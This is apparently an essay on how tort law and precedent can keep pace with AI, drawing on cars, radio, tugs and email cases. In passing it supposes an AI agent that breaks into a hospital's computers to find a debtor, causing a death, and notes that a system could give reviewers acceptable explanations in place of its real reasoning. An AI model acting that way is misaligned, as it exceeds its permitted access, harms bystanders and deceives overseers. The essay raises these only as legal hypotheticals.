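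A more serious criticism is that the tests are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons differ greatly between fields. Its measure therefore shows rapid improvement at well-defined software work, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly a chatbot's medical advice is changing.

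### One overdose and the models that follow it

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2026 and the pharmacy's prescription agent uses it. In April the agent issues a tenfold overdose. The patient sues in October, a jury decides the case three years later, and an appeals court rules a year after that. The table shows how many later models the developer would have released, first at the interval between the two Claude models and then at a slower pace.

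| Event | Date | Later models, one every 2.5 months | Later models, one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | April 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| Suit filed | October 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdict | October 2029 | 18 | 7 |
| Appellate decision | October 2030 | 22 | 9 |

If the judge instead dismissed the claim in June 2027 and the appeals court ruled a year later, the faster developer would have released eleven later models by then. A ruling on the pleadings would come more than two years sooner, but the court would have to assume the alleged facts were true and would learn nothing about how the agent failed.

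The old seven-month doubling time gives a rough idea of how different the last of these models might be. After m months, the horizon is 2^(m/7) times its starting length, so by the appellate decision, 57 months after the release, it would be about 280 times as long. This is not a forecast, because a trend that has held since 2019 may speed up or stop before 2030. Cotra also doubts that the measure will mean much for projects lasting weeks, because people can usually split them into shorter tasks.

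Counting models also exaggerates how much the legal dispute changes. If the patient's complaint is that the developer left out a program to block abnormal doses, a jury can ask the same question about the first model and the twenty-second, and a much longer time horizon need not affect the answer. But a developer can also change the facts without releasing a new model, by adding a safeguard to an old one.

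Cars became much faster while courts were still adapting the law to them. The Wisconsin driver who hit the unlit hole was going eight miles an hour, and by 1936 Nixon was writing about highway speeds. Gifford reports that the automobile fatality rate rose by 500% between 1913 and 1931. The horse rules lost their purpose in those years and the crossing rule lost much of its force, but a driver in 1935 still owed the same reasonable care as a driver in 1905.

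## Whether case-by-case decisions can keep pace with AI

An appeal over an AI accident may take years, but a developer that expects lawsuits may become more careful long before a court rules. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a California Supreme Court justice, argued that American society already regulates AI in this way. The common law provides a "first-draft regulatory framework" for any new technology, because negligence law can cover inventions that nobody foresaw. Judges can also weigh competing values in each case instead of pursuing a single goal. Cuéllar accepted that some AI risks may need regulation, but he warned against displacing tort law while judges were still working out how to apply it.

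His argument holds only if open standards such as reasonable care can cover new technology without a change in the law, and if companies take precautions because they fear future rulings. Enough disputes must also reach higher courts to set precedents, courts must be able to understand the technical facts, and the harm must be small enough for damages to compensate.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage at the mouth of Delaware Bay around midnight, in fair weather. By noon they were in a gale, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. A radio forecast would have warned the crews in time to take shelter, but the tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own sets did not work.

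In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld a trial judge's finding that tugs were unseaworthy because they had no working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner had done what nearly everyone else did. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts "must in the end say what is required". The owner of the barges the tugs were towing shared the loss because the barges' pumps had failed too.

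The court could reach this result without changing the law. A tug owner in 1900 could not have been careless for failing to supply a radio that nobody sold, but by 1928 the same standard of care required one. Similarly, the developer of the pharmacy agent could not excuse leaving out a program that blocks abnormal doses by showing that its competitors left it out too.

Hand had an easy case in one respect, because a cheap and reliable device already existed. Many AI failures have no comparable fix. He also described what a radio cost "now", in 1932, four years after the gale. A monitoring program that is cheap when a court rules may not have existed at the time of the accident, so judges would need to check what was available then.

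A flexible standard of care also leaves open whether a court should treat a chatbot as a product or a service. Judges decide this by comparing AI outputs with tangible goods. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product*, 2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld accepts this method as established but says it "lacks a foundation" because neither judges nor scholars have explained why a product's tangibility should matter.

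### Acting before a ruling

Some companies have changed their products without waiting for an appellate decision. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers while families were suing it, and Meta agreed to new protections for children when it settled with the states. It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of the courts, since both companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians.

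Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from finding out what went wrong, according to an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). Engineers have to analyse an incident to fix the system, but a written analysis gives plaintiffs evidence of fault, so companies write down less than safety requires. Suppose an engineer investigates the tenfold overdose and writes in a memo that a blocking program would have prevented it. The patient's lawyers can usually demand the memo. If she fixes the fault and writes nothing, they have less to use, but her colleagues and the company's directors learn nothing from the accident.

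Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI but takes this problem seriously. Society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, so he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". He wants the government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. Without this oversight, developers who fear lawsuits are more likely to add safeguards that outsiders can see, such as age checks, than to research unknown dangers.

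### How settlement shapes the law

A company that faces many similar claims has a reason to choose which of them reach a higher court. Suppose a developer is defending one appeal while 100 other people have similar claims against it. Losing the appeal would add $500,000 to the cost of resolving each of those claims, or $50 million in all, and winning would save the same amount.

| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
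|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer loses the appeal | 70% | 30% |
| Expected effect of a ruling on the cost of the other claims | $20 million more | $20 million less |
| What the developer should do | Settle, even at a high price | Seek a ruling |

If a claim is strong, the developer could offer the plaintiff millions more than her case is worth and still save money. She has only one claim, so she has little reason to refuse. The law would then come mostly from weak cases, and would favour developers more than it would if it came from a random sample of accidents.

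The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974. It is smaller when the plaintiffs' lawyers represent dozens of families and also care about the next case, but each client still decides whether to accept an offer. State governments may be more willing to hold out for a ruling, though nearly all of them settled with Meta.

Many disputes between companies and their customers never reach a court. Terms of service often require customers to take complaints to an arbitrator, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld clauses that also stop them from suing as a group. Arbitrators usually decide in private, their decisions don't set binding precedent, and judges can overturn those decisions only on narrow grounds. But a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or a company whose network an AI agent damages, usually hasn't agreed to such terms. Courts may therefore settle what developers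 owe strangers before they settle what developers owe their own users.

Selection also makes it hard to judge the law by who wins. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people settle when they can predict the result, which leaves mostly close cases for the courts. Each side would then win about half of those cases, whether the law was generous or harsh to the typical claimant. Other scholars have found many areas where this does not hold, for example because one side knows more or has more at stake. The argument is still a good reason to be careful with claims like the one in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) that plaintiffs "have had little success challenging technology companies in court". The later verdicts against Tesla, Meta and YouTube have also weakened that claim.

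Even an important statute can produce few court decisions. England's Consumer Protection Act has made producers strictly liable for defective products for almost forty years, but reported case law under it is limited, according to *Product liability* by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law. The Commission also says the cases suggest that claimants may struggle to prove defects and causation when the product is complex.

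### Does litigation get rid of bad rules?

In 1977 Priest and Paul Rubin separately proposed that the common law would improve even if judges didn't try to improve it. A bad rule leads to wasteful behavior and costly disputes, so people challenge it more often than a good one.

Suppose judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin, and replace the existing rule with the alternative if it comes up heads. If the bad rule is challenged four times every ten years and the good rule only once, the bad rule will last five years on average and the good rule twenty. Over a long period, the courts would apply the good rule 80% of the time.

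This process works only if people keep bringing challenges. The privity rule probably lasted longer because it discouraged such challenges. Even the five-year average in this example is long enough for a developer to replace its models many times.

In *The Evolution of Precedent*, Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that judges have personal biases and that changing a precedent takes effort. In the model, the law reaches an efficient rule only in very special circumstances. Under more plausible ones it still improves on average, partly because judges usually distinguish an earlier case instead of overruling it. The Arkansas court did this when it made an exception to its rule about frightened horses for a team travelling in the same direction as the car. The court kept what it had learned from the earlier case and added a relevant fact.

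Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether real courts settle on one rule. They studied the economic loss rule, under which a person who has lost only money generally cannot sue in tort. If a builder installs windows badly, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but he can sue for furniture ruined by rain that leaks in.

The study covered all 461 state appellate decisions that the researchers could find on the rule in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. These disputes were similar enough to compare, and in all but eleven the two sides had a contract or could have made one. The researchers recorded whether each court made an exception to the rule, and what kind. Most states recognise some exceptions, such as fraud, but only a few accept others. If the courts were settling on an efficient rule, the unusual exceptions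 should have become rarer. Because the study recorded the rule each court applied rather than who won, the selection of cases for trial was less likely to distort the result.

The states' rules moved somewhat closer together for the first twenty-five years, but in the last decade courts increasingly created exceptions that most other states rejected. Some states applied the rule more strictly over time and others less strictly, and courts reached opposite results in nearly identical cases. These findings counted against a 1973 argument by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the three researchers, that judges have personal reasons to make efficient rules.

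The study covers one commercial rule in an area where the boundary between contract and tort is disputed, and Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree sooner on less controversial questions. Virtually every state accepted strict liability for products within about twenty years. But state courts heard hundreds of appeals over similar building disputes and still did not settle on one rule. They have no appellate decision on a chatbot yet, and the best rule for AI may change while they are looking for it.

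### What a court has to understand

A jury cannot easily decide whether relying on an AI system was reasonable without some idea of how the system reached its answer. Cuéllar proposes a standard of "relational non-arbitrariness". Under this standard, someone must be able to defend the decision with reasons, the system must convey some of the complexity and competing values to its user, and the people affected must be able to discuss the decision further.

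Cuéllar also recognizes that a system could defeat this standard by giving explanations that reviewers are likely to accept instead of the real basis for its decision. Judges have sometimes required much less than he wants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing a man, although neither the man nor the court knew how the program had calculated it. The court required only a written warning about such scores.

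Many accident cases need less explanation than a sentencing decision. Hand did not have to know how a radio receiver worked, only whether one was available, what it cost and whether it would have warned the crew. Similarly, a court could decide whether a blocking program would have stopped the overdose even if it didn't know why the agent chose that dose. Deciding whether a developer should have trained a model differently would be much harder. Jurors would have to choose between experts the two sides had hired. Federal judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do.

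### Harm beyond the reach of damages

An uninsured developer worth $5 billion could pay the victims of a $200 billion disaster at most 2.5 cents for every dollar they lost. If it filed for bankruptcy, most of the lawsuits against it would stop, perhaps before any court had decided whether it was liable.

A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue and no court to hear a claim. The threat of damages deters a developer only if it expects both itself and a victim to survive, so liability does least to prevent the worst outcome. The developer's managers would still want to avoid a disaster that would kill them, but liability law would not add to that incentive.

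Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses is one response. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) still argues that liability could control AI agents, but only if the law changes in three ways. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more doubtful. He thinks managers tend to ignore extreme losses instead of paying to prevent them, and he suggests shared insurance like that of the American nuclear industry. There, each reactor operator buys private insurance and must contribute to a common pool after a large accident, and a federal statute limits the industry's liability.

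*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, approaches the problem through prevention. It says the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The gaps it lists include liability, evidence of safety before release, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop dangerous systems. Compulsory reporting needs a statute, as compulsory couplers on railway cars did.

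### Contract or regulation instead

Sharma has little faith in litigation, and she thinks government lacks the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone. She would require AI engineers to hold licences to build commercial products. The profession would set technical and ethical standards and discipline its own members. Licensing could prevent some accidents that courts would address only afterwards, but engineers would have to be willing to enforce the standards against their employers' wishes.

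In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues for settling AI liability by contract instead of tort. He objects that courts allocate risk arbitrarily and that tort victims face "casino dynamics", in which a few lucky people win large sums. He proposes that AI systems acting for a developer and its business customer negotiate who will pay if something goes wrong. A florist might get generous protection, while a hospital, whose mistakes could cost much more, would have to bear more of the risk. Legislators would set minimum terms and require developers to disclose basic facts about their models. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims.

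The main advantage of this scheme would be speed. Two companies could agree on new terms for each model, whereas a court might take years to revise a precedent. A guaranteed payment would also suit many customers better than the chance of winning a lawsuit.

People outside the contract would have less reason to like it. A reader replied to Ball that the hard question is what a careless developer owes a stranger who has agreed to nothing. Ball would let the contract provide compensation for strangers, but they would have no part in negotiating it. Their position would be close to that of Winterbottom, the coachman who could not sue over a contract other people had made. Even customers may not have much bargaining power. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers are far too free to pass liability on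 to the businesses that use their systems. Contract might work well between two large companies, but an injured pedestrian would still need tort law or a statute.

### Ways to speed courts up

American courts can group similar cases. A federal panel can send lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who manages them until trial. California has a similar procedure for its own courts and is using it for the suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs can share documents and experts instead of starting again in every case. The judge may hold a few test trials to show both sides what the other claims are worth. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube came from such a trial.

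Grouping cases can let juries hear the evidence sooner, but it may not produce appellate decisions any faster. Most grouped federal cases end without returning to the courts where they began, often because the parties settle hundreds at once. One judge's mistake can also affect every case in the group.

Many states let a federal court get a binding answer more quickly by putting an unsettled question of state law directly to the state's highest court. That court could decide whether a chatbot is a product under its state's law without waiting for a trial, but it would have to do so before anyone had tested the facts.

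The American Law Institute is working on a text on civil liability for AI that could help many courts at once, as its rule on strict liability for products did in 1965. Its council approved the project in October 2024. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld, who leads it with Ramakrishnan, said at the start that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". The Institute is therefore drafting recommended principles instead of a Restatement.

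The project's advisers were due to discuss a draft on June 26, 2026. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) listed the project as ongoing that summer, and its account of the May annual meeting mentions no vote on any part of the project. Members vote on drafts at these meetings, so an approved text is unlikely before the 2027 meeting, and judges would not have to follow it.

English lawyers have worked faster. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology. It issued one on cryptoassets in 2019, and a month later a High Court judge relied on that statement in treating Bitcoin as property. On July 7, 2026 the group published its final statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Tom Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters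 consulted, summarises its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

| Who | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|
| A careless user of AI | Liable for foreseeable harm |
| The developer of an application with a narrow purpose | Probably liable if careless |
| The developer of a general-purpose model | Usually not liable for uses it could not foresee |
| A professional who fails to use AI when competent colleagues would | Possibly negligent |
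| The producer of software that is not part of a physical product | Probably not covered by the Consumer Protection Act |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement also says that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI harms its patients, even if the hospital was careful in letting staff use the system. The hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass to a supplier.

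The statement does not bind any court, though judges will probably take notice of it. It expresses confidence that the common law can deal with AI, and it treats the causation problems raised by opaque systems as no worse than those in other fields. But Whittaker reports that it also acknowledges real uncertainty about general-purpose models, highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions. The statement is more useful for ordinary cases, such as a careless professional, than for cases such as an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

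The Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less confident two months later, calling the law on AI "patchy and confused". The two documents partly address different questions. The lawyers asked whether English private law has principles that a judge could apply, while the committee also considered regulation and whether people can get a remedy in practice.

Some gaps need legislation. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI systems, with a presumption of defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to decide whether to adopt them.

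## Whether early AI rulings will outlast the systems they concern

If courts decided AI cases faster, they might settle the law before anyone knew what a typical AI accident looked like. The argument that they will fix the law around outdated systems has four steps:

1. The first cases about a technology set the rules for it.
2. Those cases are unlike most of the ones that follow.
3. Rules tend to stay once courts have adopted them.
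4. Courts will therefore judge later systems by rules made for earlier ones.

Much of this comes from the law professor Kyle Graham. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, found five recurring patterns in how tort law has treated inventions, including cars, aircraft, radio and television, and Tasers:

- The first lawsuits may be untypical of later ones, yet the rules they produce last surprisingly long.
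- Courts may choose an analogy because two things look alike, and such analogies wear badly.
- It may be difficult to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it.
- Early users may find it harder to identify a claim and win it than people injured after the product has become common.
- Victims and lawyers who are unsure whether a claim exists may bring few lawsuits for years.

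Cars fit the first pattern. *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (Glancy, Peterson and Graham, 2016) identifies *Mason v. West* (1900) as the first published decision in an American tort suit over a car. The case concerned a frightened horse. Aircraft fit the fourth pattern, because judges in the 1930s refused to infer carelessness from crashes that killed or injured some of the first people to fly.

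Tasers show why risks and benefits are hard to separate. In 2008 a California jury found the manufacturer 15% responsible for the death of Robert Heston, whom police had shocked repeatedly, because the company had not warned officers about long exposure. A Taser may kill a man the police could have held down, but it may also save one they would otherwise have shot. The man it saves will never appear in a lawsuit, and neither will someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

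### Why rules stay

Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* attributes the persistence of legal rules to path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the steps that led to it. In one of the theory's three strands, *increasing returns*, each decision makes the next more likely to go the same way.

Suppose state courts choose one after another between rule A and rule B, and each rule starts with one authority in its favour. Each court picks a rule with a probability equal to that rule's share of the authorities, and its decision becomes another authority. If the first court picks A, the next picks A with a probability of two thirds. Over a very long series of cases, the first court's choice has a 75% chance of becoming the majority rule, although that court was equally likely to pick either one. The hundredth court's choice changes the next court's probability of picking A by less than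 one percentage point.

Real judges also consider whether a rule makes sense, and the American courts that heard hundreds of building disputes eventually diverged. But judges have a further reason to keep a rule when businesses and insurers rely on it. If courts held that a pharmacist's approval was always enough, developers would build approval screens and insurers would set their premiums accordingly. A new common-law ruling usually applies to accidents that have already happened, so dropping the rule would expose companies that had relied on it to liability for those accidents.

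The *evolutionary* strand describes long periods of stability broken by sudden changes that build on existing law. Judges often present these changes as continuity, which Abraham and White call "cloaking". *Dynamic Tort Law* (Sharkey 2023) gives the example of conversion, an old tort that makes people pay for treating someone else's property as their own. In 1990 California's highest court remarked that the tort had once settled who owned a lost horse, and refused to apply it to researchers who had developed a commercial cell line from a patient's spleen without his knowledge.

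Thirteen years later, a federal appeals court applied conversion to a company that had mistakenly given away a customer's internet domain name. The court denied that it was creating a new duty and cited the spleen case in support. What the tort covered had changed greatly under the same name.

The remaining strand, *sequencing*, concerns the order in which questions reach a court. Suppose three judges can choose among negligence, strict liability and no liability for chatbots, but each case presents only two of these options.

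| Judge | Prefers | Then | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negligence | Strict liability | No liability |
| B | Strict liability | No liability | Negligence |
| C | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |

Judge B prefers no liability to negligence, because negligence would require juries to decide how engineers should have trained a model. If the first case is a choice between negligence and strict liability, A and C choose negligence, and in a later case B and C replace it with no liability. If the first case is a choice between negligence and no liability, B and C choose no liability, and when a later plaintiff asks for strict liability, A and B grant it. The order of the cases therefore determines whether the same judges end up with no liability or strict liability. This result holds only if precedent stops them from returning to an option they have rejected.

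Precedent can also make judges less alert. Hathaway's *The Path Dependence of the Law* notes that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the decision, and so may not notice that conditions have changed. It proposes that courts relax precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. That would help courts adapt to fast-changing technology but make it harder for developers to predict what the law will require.

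Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how easily a legal rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. A ruling that a chatbot needs age checks would be fairly easy to revise, but a ruling on whether a chatbot is a product would be harder, because that label also affects who can be liable and what evidence a jury may use.

### Analogies that match the wrong thing

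When radio was new, judges compared stations with newspapers. A newspaper was strictly liable for printing a defamatory statement, and in *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932) Nebraska's highest court applied the same rule to a station that had broadcast a political speech. Both spread words to the public, but an editor can read an article before printing it, while a station may be unable to stop a live remark. In 1939 Pennsylvania's highest court rejected strict liability after the singer Al Jolson departed from his script and insulted a hotel on air.

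California's judges had a similar argument about email. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over 21 months, each to thousands of Intel employees, criticizing how the company treated its workers. He did not breach Intel's security, and he took people off his list when they asked. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property, and obtained a court order barring further messages.

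Earlier judges had extended this tort to computers in stages. A California court applied it to automated dialing that tied up a phone company's lines. Federal judges then applied it to spam that overloaded internet providers, and in 2000 to a program that visited eBay's website about 100,000 times a day. The program accounted for no more than 2% of eBay's traffic, but the judge feared that other companies would copy it. Intel wanted a further extension, because Hamidi's emails had not slowed its computers and its real complaint was that they distracted its staff.

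In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Hamidi, reasoning that an unpleasant letter may upset its reader but does not injure the mailbox. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing for several industry groups, had urged the court to treat a server like land, whose owner can exclude even a harmless intruder. The court replied that metaphor "is a two-edged sword", since people also call the internet a net or a web. It worried that Epstein's rule would make senders strictly liable to any server's owner for the effects of what they wrote.

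The dissenting judges also used metaphors. Justice Janice Rogers Brown compared Intel's system to a car, a toothbrush, livestock and a mooring buoy, among other things. Another dissent, as described by the law firm Littler, compared Hamidi to an intruder who takes over an office mail cart and leaves leaflets on 30,000 desks.

The majority also relied on analogies, but a letter was a better analogy than a plot of land because it matched the way Intel had suffered harm. Brady and Stern (2023), in *Analog Analogies*, trace the disagreement to a legal question that predates computers. Courts had never settled when an owner could sue over unwanted contact that left no lasting mark on his property. Comparing email to another object could not answer that question, because the judges also disagreed about how the law treated the other object.

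Lawyers have proposed at least four analogies for self-driving cars.

| Comparison | What is similar | What it suggests | Where it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | It carries people without a driver | The operator owes passengers a high degree of care | A lift does not meet pedestrians in its shaft |
| Aircraft autopilot | It controls a vehicle automatically | The human in charge must keep watching | A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no controls |
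| Human driver | It makes decisions in traffic | Courts judge how well it drove | One programming mistake can affect thousands of cars |
| Horse | It can misread its surroundings and do something dangerous | The owner's care and knowledge of its habits matter | A horse has no manufacturer |

David King prefers to compare self-driving cars to horses in *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2017), because both perceive their surroundings and can misunderstand them. Comparisons to lifts and autopilots leave this out. But a horse's owner can train it and learn what frightens it, while most car owners can do neither with software. A manufacturer can also correct the software in every car after one accident, as National Law Review's *Autonomous Vehicles and Emerging Tort Implications* points out. Law made for riders and stable owners gives little guidance on when a manufacturer must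 do so.

A court does not have to choose one of the four for every purpose. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), another case about cars and frightened horses, the court said its concern was "the adaptation and use, rather than the form or kind of conveyance". A court today could therefore treat a driverless taxi like a lift when deciding what the operator owes a passenger, and like a human driver when deciding whether it should have braked for a cyclist.

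### Which rules outlived their conditions

The history gives the lock-in argument mixed support.

| Rule | Kind of rule | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorists must if necessary get out and look for trains (US Supreme Court) | Fixed | 7 years | The same court limited it |
| Manufacturers owe strangers no duty of care (*Winterbottom* to *MacPherson*) | Fixed, with exceptions | 74 years | New York's judges turned the exceptions into a general duty |
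| A careless plaintiff recovers nothing (England) | Fixed | 136 years | Parliament |
| An aircraft crash is not evidence of carelessness (Fifth Circuit) | Based on what people knew about flying | 34 years | Experience of safer flying |
| Motorists must stop for a frightened horse if its handler signals (Massachusetts) | Fixed, by statute | Still in force | Nothing |
| Drivers must take reasonable care | Open standard | Still in force | Nothing |

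The reasonable care standard survived because juries could apply it to faster cars without a change in the law. Fixed rules aged much worse, though usually not because the first case was atypical. Disputes over frightened horses were as atypical as any, but the rules they produced became harmless once the horses had gone. The privity rule from *Winterbottom* did far more damage, even though the case closely resembled later ones such as *MacPherson*. Judges could have discovered what was wrong with that rule before cars arrived.

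The privity rule lasted partly because it barred most suits by injured people who had no contract with the manufacturer, while the crossing rule fell quickly because the court that made it was willing to reconsider. The money at stake explains less of the difference, since railways had as much reason as manufacturers to defend a rule that protected them.

The aircraft decisions suggest a way for judges to keep early rulings from becoming fixed. The Massachusetts court said there was "at present" no common knowledge of how airlines worked, which left later lawyers free to show that there was. A court deciding an AI case could say that its ruling depends on a particular fact, such as developers' inability to predict a certain kind of error. But somebody still has to bring a new case, and the Fifth Circuit did not change its position until long after flying had become ordinary.

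Even an open standard can favour old technology if courts measure care by what most companies do. *Torts and Innovation* argues that this penalizes innovators and rewards companies that copy conventional methods. Suppose most developers use the same program to block abnormal doses, and one invents a better safeguard that works differently. If the new safeguard misses an error that the usual program would have caught, the developer has to explain to a jury why it departed from the usual practice. Hand's decision about the tugs does not protect that developer, because it shows only that following the usual practice is not always a defence.

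Early rulings may also reflect judges' first impressions of a technology. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 American trial judges to assess either fault or damages for an accident. The accident and injuries were the same, but some judges read that a self-driving car had caused the accident and others that a human driver had. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver and awarded more compensation to its victim.

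This is good evidence of suspicion among trial judges, but their decisions do not bind other courts. Suspicion also does not always prevail, since some judges in the early aircraft cases openly wanted to protect a young industry.

### From chatbots to agents

Appeals courts have not yet ruled on chatbot liability. The cases most likely to produce a ruling involve vulnerable people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. Glancy and colleagues predicted that the first few decisions about driverless vehicles might become "unrealistically important" because there would be little else to cite. The same could happen with AI agents.

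Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to find a debtor's address. The break-in damages the computers, which delays treatment, and a patient dies. The table shows how much rulings about chatbots would help a court decide the family's claim against the developer.

| What a court might say about a chatbot | Would it help in the hospital case? |
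|---|---|
| A company that releases a system must guard against foreseeable dangers | Yes. The duty does not depend on a conversation. |
| A design can be defective because it lacks a separate safeguard | Yes. The developer might have limited which computers the agent could enter. |
| A victim can sue without having bought or used the product | Yes. The patient did neither. |
| A clear warning to users is enough | No. The patient never saw it and could not have acted on it. |
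| The developer must look for signs of distress in the user | No. The employee who gave the instruction may have been perfectly calm. |
| The user's own decision caused the harm | Usually not. The employee may not have known that the agent would break in. |
| The claim must concern design and not ideas | Seldom. The agent's commands did damage whether or not anyone read them. |

The points in early chatbot rulings that carry over to later systems concern the developer's control of a danger, and most of the misleading ones concern the user. A court might rule for a chatbot user's grieving family by basing the developer's duty on the chatbot's close relationship with the user. That ruling could hurt the case of a family whose relative was a patient harmed by an AI agent, because the patient had no relationship with the agent.

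A ruling for a developer could cause more trouble. Suppose an appeals court dismisses a claim over a shooting because the developer could not have foreseen that a particular user would turn violent. If the court relies only on that reason, the patient's family can answer that breaking into computers is a foreseeable danger of a powerful agent. If the court also says that a developer owes no duty to people who do not use its chatbot, the family may lose before anyone examines the agent's safeguards. Most of the harm from *Winterbottom* similarly came from later judges reading it more broadly than the coachman's claim required.

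Courts need to take the same care with foreseeability. A court might reasonably ask whether a developer should have expected a lonely teenager to become dependent on a chatbot. Abungu is concerned with agents that do harm through a chain of events too complex for anyone to have predicted. If a chatbot ruling made developers liable only when they could have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about, applying it to agents would excuse developers from liability for the accidents that are hardest to predict.

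Some older law may suit AI agents better. Under *Intel v. Hamidi*, an agent that reads a public website without affecting it does not commit trespass to chattels in California, while one that disables the site's computers may. The ruling has aged well because the court, though it was thinking of email and spam, tied the rule to damage and lost use, which matter just as much when an AI agent causes them.

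### When a statute is harder to change

Legislators can also write a bad forecast into law, and judges have less freedom to correct it. In 1865 Parliament limited road locomotives to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It meant these restrictions for heavy steam engines, but they also applied to the first light motor cars. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but did not free light cars from the other restrictions until 1896. Until then, even judges who thought the restrictions absurd for light cars had to apply them.

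Fixed sums of money become outdated in the same way. In 1975 California capped compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000 and did not raise the cap until 2022. By then inflation had reduced its value by more than 80%. A jury deciding the amount would have allowed for rising prices without anyone amending the law.

The first decision on a statute can be especially hard to undo. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when many Americans reached the internet through services such as America Online. The following year, a federal appeals court held that the statute protected America Online even though it had allegedly been slow to remove defamatory posts after a complaint. Other courts adopted this broad reading, and large social media companies later benefited from it. The US Supreme Court is more reluctant to overrule its interpretation of a statute than its other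 decisions, on the theory that Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees.

A legislature has advantages over a court. It can repeal a rule for a whole state or country at once, without waiting for a suitable case, and it can usually protect companies that relied on the old rule by changing the law only for the future. It can also give a statute an expiry date, like the one in the draft Great American AI Act, whereas an old precedent can stand for decades because nobody challenges it.

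Legislators could also wait until there is a specific problem to fix. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* observes that earlier automatic safety features, such as electronic stability control, saved thousands of lives without raising liability questions that courts could not handle. This is a reasonable argument against writing a complete legal code for a technology that is still changing. The argument is weaker where existing law leaves victims without a claim, as the common law did for the families of people killed in accidents.

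Rules based on the US Constitution are more durable than ordinary precedents or statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official cannot win a defamation suit over official conduct unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Sharkey describes growing calls to reconsider that standard now that false statements and faked videos spread quickly online. But no state court or legislature can lower it, and Congress cannot do so by ordinary statute.

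A decision that chatbots' words are protected speech could also outlast the systems it concerned. If a state court wrongly classified a chatbot as a service, the state legislature could correct the mistake. But if the Supreme Court gave chatbots' words broad constitutional protection in a case about conversation, only a constitutional amendment or a later Supreme Court decision could remove that protection. The justices would have good reason to say whether it extended to the instructions an agent sends to another computer.
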